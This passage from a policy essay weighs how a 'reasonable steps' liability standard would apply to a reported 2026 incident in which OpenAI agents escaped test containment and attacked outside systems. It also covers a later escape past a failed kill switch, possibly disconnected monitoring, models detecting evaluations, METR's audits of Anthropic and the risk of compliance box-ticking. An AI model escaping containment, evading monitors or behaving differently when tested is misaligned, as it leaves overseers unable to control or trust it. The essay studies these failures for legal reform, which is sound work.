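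OpenAI could also say that the test had a safety purpose. A developer that never measured what its models could do without safeguards would be less careful, and punishing such tests too readily might lead companies to run fewer of them. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, so there was no established practice for preventing one.

Finally, the harm was limited. It would have fallen far below SB 1047's threshold of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and it might not meet the threshold in an offence like Slabe's either.

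### Which case is stronger

On the published evidence, the prosecution's case looks stronger. If OpenAI had to prove that its precautions were reasonable, as it would under Slabe's offence, it would need a convincing explanation for resuming on 7 July. Believing that the problem was fixed is not enough by itself. If the authorities had the burden of proof, the result would be harder to predict, because a tribunal might decide that repairing the known flaw and carrying on was within the range of reasonable responses.

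Several missing facts could change this assessment:

- Who approved the restart, and what did they know about the message board?
- Why did on-call staff think the test could continue on 27 June?
- What did the team that noticed the internet access in May do about it?
- Had anyone independent tried to break out of the environment before OpenAI relied on it?

State attorneys general also repeated an allegation from a Reuters report that "monitoring systems had been disconnected" in earlier tests. The wording they quote does not make clear who disconnected them. It would be very damaging if staff had done so for convenience, and another serious warning if the agents had.

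### Reform and recurrence

OpenAI made large changes after the breach. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strongly and required the new monitoring for every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

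On 20 September an agent in training again reached the live internet, where it used a public chatbot, apparently with much less harm than in July. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports in its headline that the company's "kill switch" failed.

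This second escape is evidence that the August reforms were not enough, but OpenAI responded much better than in July. When an assumption in its safety case turned out to be false, it stopped work that depended on it and tested the repair before continuing. A prosecutor could use this to show that a longer pause was possible in July too. As with Capita's later improvements, that would not prove that the burden of a longer pause had seemed reasonable beforehand.

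OpenAI went further in the autumn. In October, Campbell (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews would fill much of the gap in its earlier risk assessments.

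Like Ultra's, these reforms might earn OpenAI some leniency but would probably not give it a defence for the July breach. They also raise the standard for next time, because OpenAI could hardly call another escape unforeseeable.

### Anthropic and Meta

Other developers had this problem too. Slabe reports that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the breach and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed. Anthropic said that "due to a misunderstanding" its test environments had not been sealed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes both as cases in which models reached real organisations during tests.

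Leaving an environment unsealed is a more basic mistake than missing an unknown software flaw. But OpenAI had clear warnings before its breach, and it is not known whether Anthropic or Meta had any. Anthropic also deserves some credit for looking for intrusions it might otherwise never have found.

These disclosures help OpenAI's defence a little by suggesting that even well-resourced developers found containment difficult, but they do not show that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable. If three competitors all failed to check their test environments properly, a court could conclude that the whole industry had been careless, as Hand did with the tugboats without radios.

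### The state attorneys general

The main official response from the states has come through consumer protection law. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They argued that OpenAI had been "on notice of the risks" and told it to preserve its records. They also asked it to protect whistleblowers and to stop running tests of this kind until it could show that it could do so responsibly. The letter relied on public reporting. It predates OpenAI's own account of the earlier warnings, which supports the argument about notice.

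Alabama went further three weeks later, when its Attorney General announced a subpoena for OpenAI's documents to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

A subpoena could produce the missing records, including the reasons for restarting the tests. But consumer law is poorly suited to judging the breach, because OpenAI never sold the research model to consumers and Hugging Face was not harmed as a buyer of it. A court might therefore rule only on whether OpenAI had misled its customers about safety, not on whether its precautions were reasonable.

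## Whether the standard would turn into box-ticking

A court judging OpenAI's precautions would depend heavily on documents, many of them written by OpenAI. Developers who know this might turn to box-ticking, which means producing the documents a rule requires without reducing the risk it is meant to address. Critics of compliance-based defences think these defences encourage box-ticking, and some of the research supports them.

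### How a defence can reward paperwork

To show a court that it was careful, a company usually has to rely on indirect evidence such as policies, training records and signed approvals. These cost far less than dropping a profitable agent or delaying a model, so a company that mainly wants to protect itself will produce them first. If courts accept this evidence without checking how the company really works, a competitor that spends more on effective precautions gets no extra legal protection.

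Many American laws reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argues that courts and agencies don't know enough to tell which programmes are effective, so they reward the visible parts. She reviewed the research, found little evidence that the programmes deter misconduct, and concluded that they may largely be window-dressing.

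Having little evidence that compliance programmes improve conduct doesn't show that they fail to. A good programme can uncover violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so a company's record may look worse even as its conduct improves. But Krawiec's point about courts would hold even if some programmes work, as long as judges can't tell a good one from a bad one.

Bribery enforcement may have a related fault. Yockey (2012) argues that American policy on foreign bribery encourages companies to build static programmes that cannot deal with a changing risk. Ultra's outdated threshold for high-risk countries is a small British example.

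### When judges defer to formal structures

The best evidence that courts make this mistake comes from American job discrimination cases. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers adopted grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do this when ruling on something about the employer that they could not observe directly.

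Employers adopted these structures before judges began to rely on them, so employers in effect helped write the standard that courts later applied to them.

Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the structures without examining them. This is a correlation, and a judge who already favoured the employer may have cited its policies as an extra reason. Even so, a harassment policy is poor evidence unless somebody asks whether the employer enforced it.

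A judge cannot observe how dangerous an AI model is, so safety frameworks could also turn into box-ticking. British enforcement is somewhat encouraging, since the PRA did not treat TSB's signed statements as sufficient, nor did the ICO treat Capita's accreditation as sufficient. But both are specialist regulators that spent years investigating, and a jury hearing two experts disagree might be more impressed by extensive paperwork.

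### Whether compliance programmes change conduct

Some studies are more favourable to compliance programmes. For *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), Treviño, Weaver and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 employees of six large American companies. The formal features of a programme mattered much less than whether employees thought their leaders cared about ethics and followed up on reports. Results were worse where employees believed the programme existed to protect top management from blame. A legal defence could easily create that belief, because the programme would exist partly to protect the company.

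Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared the diversity measures at 708 American workplaces with who became a manager there over three decades. Diversity training alone did very little to diversify management. Making a person or committee responsible for results did the most, and it made the other measures more effective. Promoting more women and black employees is very different from preventing a cyberattack, but the finding lends some support to naming an accountable executive, a precaution the enforcement cases support only weakly.

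Evidence on the Bribery Act itself is weaker, and nobody has a reliable count of bribes. The Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 thought the failure-to-prevent offence was particularly effective, but it relied mainly on the opinions of lawyers, businesses, campaigners and officials.

*Bribes and Firm Value* (Zeume, 2017) found that when the Act passed, share prices fell for UK companies that operated in highly corrupt regions, and these companies later expanded more slowly there. So the Act probably changed what companies did, though not necessarily by improving their procedures. Some may have avoided risky countries instead, which would have prevented honest trade as well as bribes.

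### Security certificates and breaches

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, a certificate backed by the British government. It covers five basic controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and the government says that organisations with them make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference.

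Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) found that American healthcare organisations had fewer security failures if they invested in security before an incident rather than after one. The benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had pushed them to invest, as one would expect if some of them were buying security mainly to satisfy the requirement.

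A certificate can even be a sign that its holder is less trustworthy. Benjamin Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites displaying a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, judged by outside ratings, as sites without the seal. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's requirements were too lax to keep them out. A certificate for AI developers would attract untrustworthy developers in the same way if it were easy to get.

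### Why AI is a harder case

Only a handful of developers build frontier AI, so their habits could quickly become the legal standard. But a regulator could also examine each of them in depth, which would be impossible for all the employers in the United States.

A more serious problem is that nobody has a settled measure of how safe a model is. The ICO could count how many alerts Capita had answered on time, but no comparable figure exists for a model's chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers instead test what their models can do, but a test stops being informative once models score too highly on it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that Anthropic did not adequately support this conclusion. Models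 already scored too highly on most of the tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Practice also changes so quickly that a court may struggle to find out what was normal at the time. A checklist that thoroughly covered last year's dangers could make a careless developer look diligent.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mix of test material and real use and asked which was which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

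Volkswagen's diesel cars show how badly test results can mislead a regulator. Volkswagen deliberately installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. An AI model might learn to behave better during tests without anyone intending it, so its developer could submit excellent results in good faith and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

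### METR's check on Anthropic's August report

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how many unflattering facts it contained. One was an eleven-month gap in the classifiers Anthropic uses to filter dangerous requests automatically. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier, and disclosing it meant revising its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. A safeguard can therefore look complete on paper for most of a year while part of it is missing.

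METR compared one section of the August report, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with Anthropic's private records. The speed-up matters because models that improve quickly may outpace the company's safeguards. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets its policy's threshold for this speed-up when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

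In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

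In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

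The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But anyone who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from the threshold than it believed. Abarca similarly left his supplier's caveats out of his statement to TSB's board. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable steps should therefore ask for the private versions of the developer's reports.

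This check was part of a larger assessment that took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One of the METR staff had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

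METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the main report from this work, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible given the subject, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. A court could at least examine such evidence in private.

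The terms of these reviews have improved. For a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's own report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and giving up its veto. Anthropic can still require redactions in certain categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

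### Remedies and their costs

A court could give more weight to how well a precaution performed than to what the developer wrote about it. Trying to defeat the precaution is a better measure of performance than the absence of a catastrophe, because careless developers will usually avoid one too. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. A policy document would not have revealed them. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, though METR has not verified this. Such tests mainly require time from skilled staff. They also have to keep changing, or developers will prepare for the test and neglect other attacks.

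Outside testers need independence as well as access, as an experiment in India shows. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

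Under the White House Accord, developers hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Paying into a central fund instead would cost developers little. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but an evaluator can still depend on a developer for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. A legal right of access would remove that pressure.

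Expertise will be harder to supply. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR needed eleven weeks to examine one question at one developer.

Revising official guidance on a schedule would take few resources. Outdated guidance can do harm. Security checklists long required staff to change their passwords regularly, until NIST advised against it in 2017 because people responded by choosing weak, predictable ones. But I know of no study showing that scheduled revisions reduce box-ticking, and developers would need to know which version a court would apply to them.

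If no certificate were conclusive, developers would have less certainty, but TRUSTe's seal is a good reason to accept that. A certificate should still count in a developer's favour if the certifier tested the actual controls, because otherwise careful developers would have no reason to pay for the tests.

Staff often know whether a document describes what their company really does, so protecting those who speak up is a direct remedy for box-ticking. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. Some reports will be mistaken, and some may leak trade secrets, but a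 confidential channel to a regulator would limit such leaks.

### Minimum rules beneath an open standard

Most of these remedies would make the standard even harder to predict, which strengthens the objection that "reasonable steps" is too vague for a developer to plan by. Vagueness can itself cause box-ticking, because a company that cannot tell which precautions a court will want may document all of them without improving any.

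Checklists give people something definite to do, and they can prevent errors that experts already understand. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item checklist.

The results were less impressive when a government made checklists compulsory. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, examined 101 hospitals. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been chance, even though the hospitals reported using the checklist almost every time. The earlier study may have exaggerated the benefit, because it compared each hospital only with its own past. But some staff in Ontario probably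 also ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that a detailed rule takes more work to write but less to follow, while an open standard is easier to write but leaves every company and court to work out what it means. Rules are therefore better suited to situations that come up often, and standards to those that are rare or vary a lot.

Frontier developers control access to model weights, keep logs and answer alerts every day. A legislature could set minimum rules for these tasks now, such as requiring multi-factor authentication, a minimum period for keeping logs and staff on call around the clock. Several of the companies in the enforcement cases would have failed rules like these before anybody attacked them. Developers decide much less often whether a new model is safe enough to release, and the facts differ each time, so that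 decision needs the open standard.

Minimum rules would also limit how weak developers could make the frameworks they write for themselves, and would reduce the incentive to promise less. Developers might treat the minimum as all they have to do, so the statute should state that meeting the rules is necessary for the defence but not enough for it. A developer whose logs had disappeared after an hour could then lose the defence without a long argument between experts. Even a developer that had followed every rule would still have to explain why it released the model.
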